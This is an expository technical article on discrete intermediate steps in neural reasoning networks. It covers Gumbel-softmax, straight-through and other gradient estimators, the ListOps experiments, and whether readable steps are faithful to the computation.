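# Discrete intermediate steps in neural reasoning models, and whether they make the computation inspectable

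## How a reasoning step is made discrete, and what inspecting it could mean

A discrete intermediate step is a point in a neural network's computation where the network replaces a vector of real numbers with one choice from a finite set, such as the ten digits, and continues from that choice. Researchers build such steps into networks that reason in several stages, both to help them generalize to longer problems than those in the training data and because a person can read a digit, unlike a vector.

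Many of these networks apply one block of layers repeatedly, and each pass takes as input the hidden vector that the previous pass produced. In a graph neural network, for instance, every node has a hidden vector, which the network updates on each round using the vectors of neighbouring nodes. Hidden vectors hold whatever the network has computed so far, and ordinary training shapes their contents only through their effect on the final answer.

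A model's internal vectors are hard to read because no coordinate has an assigned meaning, and one fact can spread over hundreds of coordinates. A single neuron can also be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) attributes polysemantic neurons in language models to the density of the computation. It also observes that most interpretations of such models describe a stand-in, which is a second model with a short list of readable features, trained to match the first. Those features can be trusted only to the extent that the stand-in computes what the original computes.

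Discretization aims to make the network's own intermediate state readable, rather than relying on a stand-in for it. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) remarked in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* that discrete representations are often more interpretable than continuous ones. Friede and Niepert (2023) chain several discrete steps in *Efficient Learning of Discrete-Continuous Computation Graphs* and describe the operations of their trained networks as "verifiable and more interpretable". How far that description is justified depends on how the steps work.

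### From a vector to a choice and back

Friede and Niepert write the generic component in four lines. It takes a hidden vector u and outputs a vector v of the same size:

- θ = g(u). A small network g turns u into k scores, one per category. These scores are the logits.
- pᵢ = exp(θᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ). The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.
- z ~ p. The component draws one category and writes it as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the place of that category and 0 everywhere else.
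- v = h(z). A second function h turns the choice back into a vector. Usually h multiplies z by a learned matrix with one row per category, so that a one-hot z simply picks out a row, the embedding of the chosen category.

The next step receives v instead of u. If there are ten categories, v can take only ten values, however many coordinates it has, so it carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits. The set of categories depends on the task. Friede and Niepert use the 19 numbers from 0 to 18 for sums of two handwritten digits, and one category per entity for questions about a knowledge graph (a database of entities and the relations between them).

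The third line makes training difficult. Networks learn by gradient descent. Backpropagation computes how a tiny change in each parameter would change the loss, and the training procedure adjusts the parameter accordingly. But a tiny change usually leaves the choice the same. As Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016) explain in *The Concrete Distribution*, the derivative of the argmax, the function that returns the position of the largest value, is zero everywhere except at the boundaries where the choice flips, and there it is undefined. The parameters upstream of the choice therefore get no training signal.

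### Sampling with Gumbel noise

The usual remedy starts by moving the randomness out of the way. For each category, draw a number Uᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute gᵢ = −log(−log Uᵢ). Noise of this shape follows the Gumbel distribution. Add it to the logits and take the largest:

i* = argmaxᵢ (θᵢ + gᵢ)

This method, the Gumbel-max trick, selects each category with exactly its softmax probability. The quantity −log Uᵢ has an exponential distribution with rate 1, so the largest θᵢ + gᵢ corresponds to the smallest of k independent exponential variables with rates exp(θᵢ). The probability that a given variable is the smallest is its rate divided by the sum of the rates, which is the softmax formula.

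Now chance enters only as an outside input, and the rest is a fixed function of the logits. The argmax still blocks the gradient, however. Jang and colleagues and Maddison and colleagues independently made the same substitution in 2016, the former under the name Gumbel-softmax and the latter under the name Concrete distribution. They replace the argmax with a softmax whose inputs they first divide by a temperature τ:

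zᵢ = exp((θᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((θⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

For any τ above zero this is a smooth function of the logits, and backpropagation goes through it as through any other layer. Take three categories with logits (2, 0.5, 1), values that Friede and Niepert use in an illustration, and one draw of noise:

| | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Softmax probability | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
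| Gumbel noise in this draw | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Noisy logit | 2.1 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Hard sample (argmax) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Soft sample at temperature 10 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Soft sample at temperature 1 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Soft sample at temperature 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.98 |

The first category has the highest probability, but in this draw the noise causes the third to be selected. Over many draws, the third would be selected 23% of the time. A hard step passes on only the third category's embedding. A soft step at temperature 1 passes on a blend of 36% of the first embedding, 10% of the second and 54% of the third. This blend is not the embedding of any category. At temperature 0.1 the blend is almost entirely the third embedding, and at 10 it is close to an even mixture.

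The temperature does not change which category has the largest entry in a soft sample. Maddison and colleagues prove that rounding soft samples to their largest entry gives the original categorical distribution at any temperature. The temperature does affect how much weight the other categories keep and how well training goes. Jang and colleagues find that at low temperatures the samples are almost one-hot but the gradients vary greatly from draw to draw, while at high temperatures the gradients are steady but the samples are smooth blends. They recommend starting at a high temperature and lowering it during training to a small value above zero.

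After training, discrete choices replace the blends. Jang and colleagues convert every sample to a one-hot vector for evaluation. Friede and Niepert either sample with the Gumbel-max trick at test time or remove the noise as well and take the category with the highest logit, which would always be category 1 in the table. The later layers were trained on blends but now receive one-hot vectors, and the loss of performance that can result is called the discretization gap. Chaining soft steps also tends to shrink the gradient before it reaches the early steps, so longer chains are harder to train.

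### Hard values forward, smooth gradients backward

The straight-through estimator keeps blends out of the forward computation even during training. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) gave the method its name and credits the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. The network computes with a hard threshold that outputs 1 or 0, and the backward pass treats that threshold as the identity function, so the gradient passes straight through. The estimator is biased, meaning that even on average it does not equal the true gradient. It has the right sign for a single layer of neurons, but this is not guaranteed when the gradient has to cross more layers, as it does in any network that reasons in several steps.

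Jang and colleagues combined the idea with their own. In the straight-through version of Gumbel-softmax, the forward pass uses the hard sample, (0, 0, 1) in the table, and the backward pass uses the gradient of the soft sample, (0.36, 0.10, 0.54). In code this takes one line:

output = soft + stopgrad(hard − soft)

Here stopgrad leaves its argument unchanged in the forward pass and treats it as a constant in the backward pass. The two soft terms cancel in the forward pass, leaving the discrete value, and only the first contributes a gradient. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) also uses discrete values in the forward pass and soft gradients in the backward pass. It acknowledges that this biases the gradient, but reports effective optimization across its applications.

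*A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) notes that papers use the term "straight-through estimator" in different ways. Some mean the crude version with a constant derivative, while others mean a gradient estimator derived for neurons that are randomly on or off. In the broad sense, which is enough for discussing reasoning steps, the forward pass makes a hard choice and the backward pass uses the gradient of a smooth substitute. This is attractive to someone who wants to read the steps because the later layers never receive a blend of the options, either during training or afterwards.

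### Codebooks

The other common way to discretize has no logits. van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, keep a codebook, a learned table of K vectors of the same dimension as the hidden vector. The network measures the distance from its hidden vector to every entry and substitutes the nearest one:

output = e_k, where k = argminⱼ ‖hidden − eⱼ‖

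Their network, the VQ-VAE, is an autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses an image or a sound into codes and a decoder rebuilds the original from them. The nearest-entry rule has no useful gradient either, so training again uses a straight-through estimator, which copies the gradient at the decoder's input unchanged to the encoder's output. The codebook therefore gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so the loss includes a term that pulls each codebook entry towards the encoder outputs that select it. A second added term, with a weight of 0.25 in their experiments, keeps the encoder's outputs close to the entries they select.

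*Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) describes codebooks and Gumbel-softmax-style categorical bottlenecks as two ways to make representations discrete. Codebook entries are only numbered, so a reader cannot tell what entry 317 of 512 means without comparing many inputs that select it. Such comparisons can reveal what the codes represent. Van den Oord and colleagues report that codes learned from raw speech captured phonemes, although the training data had no phoneme labels. But a meaning discovered this way has exceptions and borderline cases, whereas a designer who uses digits as categories can try to fix their meaning in advance.

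### ListOps

The task on which this is easiest to see is ListOps, which Nangia and Bowman (2018), in *ListOps*, created as a diagnostic test. An example is a nested expression in prefix notation, with the operation before its arguments:

max[2 9 min[4 7] 0] = 9

The inner list has the value 4, the smaller of 4 and 7. The outer list then takes the maximum of 2, 9, 4 and 0. The other operations are MED, the median, and SUM_MOD, the last digit of the sum. The answer is always a single digit. Nangia and Bowman's set has 90,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, with an average tree depth of 9.6. They deliberately chose easy operations because they wanted to test whether a network could discover the nesting from the final answers alone. The leading models at the time could not, though *Ordered Memory* (2019) later reached 99.9% accuracy.

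The task is also useful for studying intermediate steps, because every inner list has one true value that a few lines of code can compute. An experimenter can therefore grade the steps as well as the answer. Intermediate accuracy is the share of intermediate values that equal the true results.

Friede and Niepert generated their own version, with training expressions of depth 1 to 5. Their network first assigns each token to an operation, then runs a graph neural network for five rounds over the resulting tree. After each of the first four rounds, it discretizes the vector at every node to one of the ten digits. In the intended computation, the node for min receives 4 and 7 and takes the value 4, and in a later round the node for max receives 2, 9, 4 and 0 and takes the value 9.

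The digits in intermediate steps get their meaning from two parts that the network reuses. The function g, which computes the logits of an intermediate step, is also the classifier that outputs the final answer. The table that turns the chosen digit back into a vector also embeds the digits of the input. So when an intermediate node holds a 4, it passes on the same vector the network uses for a 4 in the original expression, which is a much better reason to call it "4" than any resemblance a person might notice afterwards.

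### Four claims about a readable step

Suppose that such a network shows a 4 at the inner list of max[2 9 min[4 7] 0] and then outputs 9. Someone who says that its reasoning is now open to inspection might mean any of four things:

- The step can be read: the state is a digit with a known meaning.
- The step is correct: the value of min[4 7] really is 4.
- The answer depends on the step: with another digit in that place, the network would have carried on from that other digit.
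- Nothing else carries the information: the later steps have no other access to the value of the inner list.

Writers on discrete reasoning often conflate whether a step is inspectable with whether it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an interpretation's readability and its plausibility (how convincing people find it) from its faithfulness (how accurately it represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction). By the same distinction, a step is inspectable if a person can read its value and check it, and faithful if the model uses it in the way its reading suggests.

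Discretizing a reasoning step into named categories makes it readable more or less by construction. The category assigned may still be wrong, but discretization makes this easy to test wherever the true value is available.

A reasoning step can be correct without being faithful, or faithful without being correct. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes Oana-Maria Camburu, who warns in her definition against confusing a faithful explanation with a ground-truth argument for solving the task. A correct explanation can be unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion by different reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human-provided gold labels, because an interpretation has to account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes. If a network computes 7 for min[4 7] and then uses the 7 in later steps, the step is wrong but faithful. High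 accuracy on intermediate steps is therefore evidence that the steps are correct, but at most weak evidence that the model uses them.

A correct answer also doesn't show that the intermediate steps were correct. In max[2 9 min[4 7] 0], the answer is 9 whatever digit the inner list yields, since no digit exceeds 9. Friede and Niepert found something similar in the structure of the tree. In max[2 max[4 7]], the answer is 7 whether the network attaches the 7 to the inner or the outer max, so the network can reach the right answer with the wrong tree.

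To test whether the answer depends on an intermediate value, an experimenter must make an edit that should change the answer. In the same expression, overwriting the inner 4 with a 1 does not change the answer, even if the network is perfectly faithful, because 9 is still the maximum. If the 9 is replaced with a 3, the expression becomes max[2 3 min[4 7] 0], and the answer is 4. Overwriting the inner value with 1 should now give 3, and overwriting it with 8 should give 8. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) builds this requirement into its method for language models. It defines a model as faithful if the final decision causally depends on the intermediate representation. To test this, the experimenter edits the representation, holds the input fixed, and uses only tasks in which each edit implies a definite new answer.

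Faithfulness has several senses. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) distinguishes explanatory faithfulness, which requires an explanation to reflect the decision process, from causal faithfulness, which also requires the prediction to depend on the reasoning trace. The causal sense applies only when a system produces the trace before the prediction, as it does with discrete steps but not with an explanation written after the answer.

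Discrete steps also suit a second condition, from *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). The paper counts an attribution, a set of scores for what influenced an output, as faithful only relative to a family of interventions. The scores must predict the effects of those interventions within a stated tolerance, and the interventions must produce states that training has covered. Nudging a continuous hidden vector may create a vector that no input would ever produce. Replacing the embedding of 4 with that of 1 at least gives the later layers a vector covered by training, although training would not have covered 1 as the minimum of 4 and 7.

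A network that depends on the inner 4 may also receive the same information through a side channel, meaning any path that reaches a later step without going through the discrete value. One example is a connection that adds the old hidden vector u to the output v. Friede and Niepert use such connections to help training and remove them completely at test time, because they want purely discrete representations. The original expression can also be a side channel, since a later step with access to the 4 and the 7 can recompute the minimum without using the inner step's result.

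Soft steps are themselves a side channel, because the proportions in a blend of categories can hold far more information than the name of the leading category. A blend of ten categories, for example, has nine independent proportions, each a real number. Van den Oord and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to train their autoencoder from scratch with a relaxation that went gradually from soft to hard. The decoder always learned to invert the soft code, "so that no actual quantisation took place". Reading off the nearest code during that training would have given a poor idea of what the decoder was using.

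The two claims also need different evidence. One well-chosen intervention can show that an answer depends on a step. Showing that nothing else carries the information requires examining the network's connections and ruling out every other path. An architecture with no other path is stronger evidence for this than a behavioural test that fails to find one.

Even a step that meets all four criteria describes only the states between the passes, not the block that computes them. *Language Models with Rationality* (2023) makes a similar distinction. In its system, REFLEX, a logical solver looks for a consistent set of beliefs among statements that a language model has produced, and the answer follows from that set. The explanation is faithful to the overall system, but the paper explicitly makes no claim about how the language model works inside. Similarly, "4, then 9" could be a faithful record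 of a ListOps network while the arithmetic that turns 4 and 7 into 4 remains opaque.

Jacovi and Goldberg advise readers to verify claims that a model is inherently interpretable, using the same tests as for any other model. Their cautionary example is attention, the weights with which a network draws on different parts of its input. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation of the model until later work cast doubt on it. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect strict faithfulness to be out of reach for most methods, so they recommend assessing the degree of faithfulness by model, task and region of the input space. This suits discrete steps, since a network could easily use its steps faithfully on short expressions and less so on long ones. Faithfulness also has to be measured indirectly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that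 nobody can observe the decision process itself, so researchers rely on proxies that make different assumptions and whose results can vary across tasks and models.

A person can read the 4 directly from a discrete network's intermediate step. Evidence is needed to determine whether the network reached its answer only through that 4, and whether the 4 has the same meaning in the computation that a person would give it.

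## Why chains of discrete steps are hard to train

A network's intermediate steps must be hard (discrete) when it runs if people are to read them, but gradient descent requires a smooth function to differentiate. Soft steps, which pass on blends of the discrete options, provide a usable gradient, but it is the gradient of a different network from the one that will be used. Hard steps match the network in use but have no usable gradient, so training has to approximate one. The approximation is tolerable for a single step, but the problem grows quickly when several steps are chained.

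Training tries to minimize the expected loss over all the choices the network might make. This loss has a gradient because it changes smoothly with the logits, since making a good choice slightly more likely lowers it slightly. Gourevitch, Durmus and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models*, explain why differentiating a hard sample misses this gradient. For a fixed draw of the noise, the choice changes only in jumps as the logits change, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Averaging that derivative over many draws also gives zero. The true gradient usually isn't zero, because it comes from the jumps that the derivative leaves out.

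Computing the exact gradient requires evaluating the loss for every combination of choices, and L choices among K categories have Kᴸ combinations. Four digits have 10,000 combinations, while a ten-node tree with a new digit at every node after each of four rounds has 10⁴⁰. Training therefore relies on estimates from one or a few samples, which can be wrong on average (bias) or scatter widely around their average (high variance).

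### Estimating the gradient of one choice

To compare the main estimators, suppose a step outputs x, which is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, and the loss is 10 when x is 1 and 11 when x is 0. The true gradient of the expected loss with respect to the logit for 1 is 0.9 × 0.1 × (10 − 11) = −0.09.

REINFORCE (1992) multiplies the loss by the gradient of the log-probability of the choice. In the example, this gives 10 × 0.1 = 1 when the step picks 1, and 11 × (−0.9) = −9.9 when it picks 0. The average equals the true gradient, −0.09, so the estimator is unbiased, but nine out of ten estimates have the wrong sign. Subtracting the average loss, 10.1, from each loss first changes the two estimates to −0.01 and −0.81, which have the same average and much lower variance. More elaborate versions subtract a quantity that tracks the loss more closely. For example, REBAR (2017) uses the loss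 on a Gumbel-softmax blend.

The straight-through estimator multiplies the slope of the loss at the chosen value by the derivative of the probability, which is 0.09 here. For the loss to have a slope, it must be defined between 0 and 1, even though the hard network uses only those two values. If the loss is 11 − x, the slope is −1 everywhere, so every estimate is −0.09, which is the true gradient. If the loss is 11 − x² instead, the losses at 0 and 1 do not change, so neither does the true gradient. But the slope is now −2 at x = 1 and 0 at x = 0, and the average estimate is −0.162. Gourevitch and colleagues point out that smooth functions can agree on every discrete choice and still produce different gradients, and that the straight-through estimator is unbiased when the loss is linear.

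ReinMax, an estimator from 2023, is unbiased for quadratic losses as well. In expectation, it uses the average of the slopes at the two ends. In the example, this average is (−2 + 0)/2 = −1, so ReinMax recovers −0.09. This is an improvement for one step, but in a chain, an early choice affects the loss through every later layer and choice, so there is no reason to expect the loss to be linear or quadratic in that early choice.

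Gumbel-softmax replaces each discrete choice with a weighted blend of the options. It gives an unbiased gradient of the expected loss with these blends, which differs from the expected loss with discrete choices. Lowering the temperature brings the two losses closer together but increases the variance of the gradient.

| Estimator | What later layers receive in training | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
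| REINFORCE | A hard choice | None | High |
| Straight-through | A hard choice | None if the loss is linear | Low |
| ReinMax | A hard choice | None if the loss is linear or quadratic | Higher than straight-through |
| Gumbel-softmax | A blend | Smaller at low temperature | Larger at low temperature |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | A hard choice | Smaller at low temperature | Larger at low temperature |
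| Gumbel-Rao | A hard choice | In theory the same as straight-through Gumbel-softmax | Lower than straight-through Gumbel-softmax |

Gumbel-Rao, the last in the table, first draws the hard choice and then averages the soft gradient over several draws of noise that would all have led to that choice. Wang and Bui (2026), in *Beyond ReinMax*, apply the same averaging to ReinMax. In a small autoencoder with a discrete code, they measured the standard deviation of the gradient estimates over 1,024 draws with the input held fixed, and found 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for the straight-through estimator. They traced the difference to a term in ReinMax that depends on the sampled category. Using the most likely category in that term instead reduced the figure to 2.9, but added so much bias that the estimator stopped working. Their own two variants have more bias than ReinMax in practice and take around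 three times as long to compute as estimators without the averaging, but they train autoencoders better.

Gourevitch and colleagues replace the Gumbel noise with Gaussian noise, which their method removes in stages until a nearly one-hot vector remains. With a single stage, the method is equivalent to the straight-through estimator. It matches or beats earlier estimators on their benchmarks. But it has the same trade-off as before, because as the samples become closer to discrete, large regions of noise lead to nearly the same output, with sharp boundaries between them, and the gradient becomes uninformative. Neither paper's benchmarks test a chain of reasoning steps like the one in ListOps.

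The nearest evidence on long sequences comes from *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025), which examines simulations with random choices at successive time steps. With Gumbel-softmax at temperature 1, individual gradient estimates vary little, but their average moves steadily away from the true gradient as the simulation gets longer. A reasoning network has fewer steps than most simulations, but each of its steps also depends on earlier choices.

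### Why unused categories stay unused

Bias and variance describe errors in a gradient that at least arrives. Friede and Niepert show that in a network with discrete steps it may hardly arrive at all. Their argument begins with the derivative of a soft sample z with respect to one logit θⱼ:

∂zᵢ/∂θⱼ = zⱼ(1 − zⱼ)/τ if i = j, and −zᵢzⱼ/τ otherwise

Both cases contain the factor zⱼ. Squaring the derivatives and adding them up over all categories i gives

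Σᵢ (∂zᵢ/∂θⱼ)² = (zⱼ²/τ²) × [(1 − zⱼ)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ zᵢ²] ≤ 2zⱼ²/τ²

The inequality holds because the entries of z are positive and add up to 1, so neither of the two terms in the square brackets can exceed 1. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss L on θⱼ combines these derivatives with the gradient of L at the sample, and the size of the result is at most the product of their sizes:

|∂L/∂θⱼ| ≤ (√2/τ) × ‖∂L/∂z‖ × zⱼ

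A category with a small share of the blend therefore gets a small gradient, however useful it would be to the later layers. In the three-category example with noisy logits 2.1, 0.8 and 2.5, the second category has 30% of the blend at temperature 10, and its logit can receive at most about 4% of the gradient at the sample. At temperature 0.1, its share is about 4 × 10⁻⁸, and the bound falls to less than a millionth. As training approaches hard steps, such a category gets less gradient from each draw, unless the noise happens to give it a larger share.

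Friede and Niepert saw this happen when they trained a network to add handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The network tended to leave some categories unused and to assign images of two different digits to the same category. In one run, the gradient on an unused category's logit stayed tiny until the category suddenly came into use and its average share jumped to 0.1, the share expected for one of ten equally common digits. Accuracy plateaued until then. For a reader, this is worse than slow training, because the step is readable during the plateau but the reader can't tell from the label that it covers two digits.

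The problem does not arise if the loss is the cross-entropy on the step itself, −log zⱼ for the correct category j. The gradient of this loss with respect to zⱼ is −1/zⱼ, which cancels the factor of zⱼ in the softmax derivative, zⱼ(1 − zⱼ)/τ. The logit therefore receives a gradient of size (1 − zⱼ)/τ, which is largest when the correct category has almost no weight. Training a step directly on its correct value thus removes an obstacle that is present when a network is trained only on the final answer.

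### Why confident steps block the gradient

The same algebra gives a slightly tighter bound, with zⱼ(1 − zⱼ) in place of zⱼ, so the gradient also vanishes for a category that already has nearly all the weight. Friede and Niepert call such steps saturated and compare them to older deep networks' sigmoid units, whose outputs flatten near 0 and 1.

If a step gives 0.99 of its weight to one category at temperature 1, the derivative of that entry with respect to its own logit is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. To reach the first of four such steps, the gradient has to pass through all four, and the softmax derivatives alone multiply it by

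0.0099⁴ ≈ 1 × 10⁻⁸

This calculation omits the derivatives of the embedding table and of the layers that compute the logits. They are also factors in the full product and can make it larger or smaller, but they would have to be very large to make up for a factor of a hundred million. If each step gave only half of its weight to its leading category, the corresponding product would be 0.25⁴, or about 0.004.

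The 1/τ in the formula doesn't help much. With two categories, a weight of 0.99 at temperature 1 becomes 0.9999 at temperature 0.5. Dividing by 0.5 doubles the derivative, but the sharper softmax makes it about a hundred times smaller, leaving it at 0.0002. A straight-through estimator, which makes the forward pass hard, doesn't help either if the backward pass uses the derivative of the soft sample, because that derivative contains the same factors.

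Confident steps are better for someone reading the chain, because a soft step that puts 0.99 on one category is nearly the same as a hard choice of that category. But once later steps become confident, they pass very little gradient back to earlier steps. If an early step has settled on a bad use of its categories by then, there may be almost no gradient left to correct it.

Friede and Niepert confirmed the pattern on ListOps. They recorded the mean size of the gradient at each round after 1, 20 and 80 epochs of training (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Without countermeasures, the gradient was smaller at rounds further from the loss. They propose two changes that are needed only during training.

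### Raising the noise during training

The usual Gumbel-softmax recipe keeps the noise fixed and lowers the temperature. Friede and Niepert do the reverse, keeping the temperature τ fixed and multiplying the noise by a scale β that rises during training:

zᵢ = exp((θᵢ + βgᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((θⱼ + βgⱼ)/τ)

Unlike the temperature, the noise scale β affects which category has the largest entry. That category follows the distribution softmax(θ/β) instead of softmax(θ). For logits of (2, 0.5, 1), the second category has the largest entry in 14% of draws at β = 1, 23% at β = 2 and 28% at β = 4. Raising β therefore gives an unlikely category a large share of the blend more often, and the bound on its gradient rises whenever that happens. Large noise also occasionally changes the outcome of a saturated step and lets some gradient through to the steps before it.

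The schedule is βₜ = τ(1 − e^(−γt)), where t counts training steps and γ sets the speed. β starts at zero, where the step is an ordinary noiseless softmax, and approaches τ. At β = τ, dividing by the temperature leaves the noise at its standard size and the logits at θ/τ, so the step is a Gumbel-softmax at temperature 1 with smaller logits. The schedule alone therefore never makes the steps discrete. The blends come close to one-hot only if the network learns logits large enough to overcome the noise.

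A toy experiment with two logits and a constant target shows why the noise should start low. Low noise trained the logits more steadily at first, but once the probabilities had saturated, only the higher noise levels kept the gradient large enough. On the digit-addition task, a network with a constant temperature of 8 and a constant noise scale of 1 averaged no more than 70% accuracy over eight runs. Raising the noise worked better than lowering the temperature, and the runs left their plateaus earlier and more consistently.

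### Shortcuts that disappear

The second change lets the gradient bypass the discrete step through a residual connection, which adds the hidden vector u to the embedding h(z) of the choice. This part of the gradient gets through even when the softmax is saturated, because the derivative of u with respect to itself is 1.

A permanent shortcut would be a side channel, so Friede and Niepert drop it at random during training:

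- with probability 1 − α, the next step receives u + h(z);
- with probability α, it receives only h(z).

During training, α rises linearly from 0 to 1, so the shortcuts are gone by the end. The average derivative of the step's output with respect to its input is (1 − α) plus any contribution from the softmax. Halfway through training, when α = 0.5, four shortcuts in a row pass on an average of 0.5⁴, or about 6%, of the gradient if each drops out independently. The saturated softmax derivatives alone would pass on about a millionth of a percent.

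At the start of training, α and β are both zero, so the network is continuous and deterministic, and every hidden vector passes straight through. Training then adds randomness and discreteness together. On ListOps, networks with dropped shortcuts had much more even gradients across the rounds.

The ablation compares the full method with versions that lack one or both changes. All four use a temperature of 1. The last two columns give accuracy on expressions deeper than any in training.

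| Training method | Task accuracy | Accuracy at depth 8 | Accuracy at depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise schedule and dropped residuals | 96.1% ± 0.4 | 92.6% ± 1.1 | 86.9% ± 4.9 |
| Without the noise schedule | 95.1% ± 1.7 | 90.5% ± 2.4 | 83.7% ± 4.0 |
| Without the residuals | 74.8% ± 11.5 | 70.5% ± 9.3 | 66.7% ± 8.8 |
| Without either | 56.2% ± 5.0 | 53.1% ± 6.6 | 49.2% ± 7.1 |

The residuals matter most. Removing them lowers task accuracy by 21 percentage points and makes it much less predictable from run to run. Without the residuals, the noise schedule adds almost 19 points. With them, it adds only one, which is less than the spread of the runs without the schedule, but it helps the network recover the tree structure of the expression more precisely. Average precision rises from 76.9% to 82.3%, and the spread falls from 12.1 points to 1.2. Intermediate accuracy falls in the same order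 as task accuracy.

Friede and Niepert write that training the network without the two changes is "entirely impossible". That overstates the problem, since the network still gets 56% of ten-way answers right without them, but it would be a poor basis for studying reasoning steps. With both changes, the discrete network's accuracy on expressions of the trained depth is within a percentage point of the 96.8% reached by a similar network that keeps its node vectors continuous. Using discrete steps need not reduce accuracy much on this task, provided that training includes help that can later be removed.

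The paper acknowledges that, even with this help, networks with discrete steps remain considerably harder to train than standard ones. It also leaves open how to use dropped residuals for structural choices, such as which node is another's parent, or in settings that allow only discrete decisions throughout. A shortcut needs a continuous vector that can stand in for the choice, and one isn't always available.

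### The discretization gap

Even when training succeeds, it may succeed only for the soft network. The discretization gap is the difference in accuracy or loss between running the same trained weights with soft steps and with hard ones. Two runs could reach the same accuracy with different intermediate values, so a gap of zero doesn't show that the soft and hard networks compute in the same way. A large gap shows that the network learned to depend on blended values that hard steps don't allow, but the hard network's steps are still discrete.

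In *Mind the Gap*, Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) study the gap in logic gate networks. Each neuron in such a network takes two bits and applies one of the 16 possible two-input logic gates, such as AND or OR, so the finished network runs very efficiently on ordinary hardware. In these networks, the discrete choice selects the operation instead of the value passed on, and it stays the same for every input once training ends, but the training problem is the same. In the original method, each neuron has 16 logits and uses smooth versions of the gates that accept numbers between 0 and 1. It outputs a softmax-weighted average of all 16 gates during training, then keeps only the gate with the highest logit.

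Suppose a neuron has 60% of its weight on AND and 40% on OR. Given the inputs 1 and 0, it outputs 0.4 during training, because AND gives 0 and OR gives 1. After training, it becomes an AND gate and outputs 0 for the same inputs. The neurons in the next layer were trained with the 0.4, and they can't be fine-tuned to adapt to the 0 once they are gates, because gates have no parameters.

Yousefi and colleagues add Gumbel noise to the logits and use a straight-through estimator, so that each neuron applies a single gate in every forward pass, even during training. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with networks of 12 layers and 256,000 neurons per layer. The method reduced the discretization gap by 98%. Each training iteration took about 5% longer, but the networks matched the original method's best accuracy in far fewer iterations, which made training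 4.5 times faster overall. The share of unused gates, meaning neurons that training had brought little closer to settling on one of the 16 gates, fell from 49.81% to 0%.

The undecided neurons probably account for much of the gap, since a neuron that has settled on one gate behaves almost identically in soft and hard form. They also cause a mismatch in straight-through training, where noise makes the choice of gate random during training but the finished network always uses the top gate. A neuron that used its top gate only 60% of the time during training would therefore behave differently afterwards, even though it never passed on a blend of gates.

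To separate the effects of the noise and the hard gates, Yousefi and colleagues also trained a network with noise but soft gates. The noise alone affected both training speed and the gap. Adding the hard forward pass reduced the gap further but slowed convergence somewhat, a small example of the tradeoff between usable gradients and fidelity. In networks of 6 to 12 layers, the original method's gap was larger in deeper networks, while the gap with Gumbel noise and hard gates stayed low at every depth.

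The paper explains the effect of the noise with a formula. If 𝓛 is the loss, θ a neuron's logits and g the noise, the expected loss is approximately

E[𝓛(softmax((θ + g)/τ))] ≈ 𝓛(softmax(θ/τ)) + (π²/12τ²) × tr(H)

where tr(H), the trace of the Hessian matrix, adds up the curvature of the loss in all directions. Minimizing the noisy loss therefore also favours flat regions, where moving from a blend to a single gate should change the loss less. The argument is plausible but incomplete. The approximation omits terms of order 1/τ³, which are small only when τ is large, whereas the paper expects the strongest smoothing at low temperatures such as 0.1. Replacing a blend by a single gate is also a large move for a neuron that hasn't settled. The measured curvature did fall with the temperature, as the formula predicts, and the paper describes a full theory of the gap as an open challenge.

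Temperature still needed tuning. Accuracy was highest at a temperature of 1, where it reached 57.8%. At 0.25 it reached 57.3%, but training came within a point of its best accuracy about twice as fast. At 2 the best accuracy was only 49.0%. The gap was small at every temperature tested, so a small gap alone doesn't indicate that a network has trained well.

The 98% reduction applies to a gap that was already modest. In a separate comparison of smaller, six-layer networks, the original method lost 1.31 points of test accuracy on CIFAR-10 when it switched to hard gates, and less than 0.4 points on several black-and-white image datasets such as MNIST. The results show that hard training can nearly eliminate the gap in image classifiers, mostly on one dataset. It is unclear whether hard training would work as well in a network that chooses a new digit at each reasoning step, because there the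 choice varies with the input and a wrong choice affects the next one.

### When a network commits to its choices

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tracked the gap throughout training, not only at the end. Its Discrete Transformer is a small network for algorithmic tasks, such as adding the last two numbers of a sequence, and is designed to be converted into a program later. Each module selects its inputs from a list of numbers. The selections begin as blends and become nearly one-hot as the temperature falls from 10 to 0.1.

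Zhang and colleagues argue that plain Gumbel-softmax often gets stuck in local optima and doesn't produce strictly sparse selections, since a softmax never gives any option a weight of exactly zero. They therefore mix it with sparsemax, an alternative that can assign zero weights. The weight on sparsemax is (10 − τ)/9.9, which rises from 0 to 1 as the temperature τ falls from 10 to 0.1. The temperature falls by a constant factor per epoch, so it reaches 1 halfway through training, when sparsemax already has 91% of the weight.

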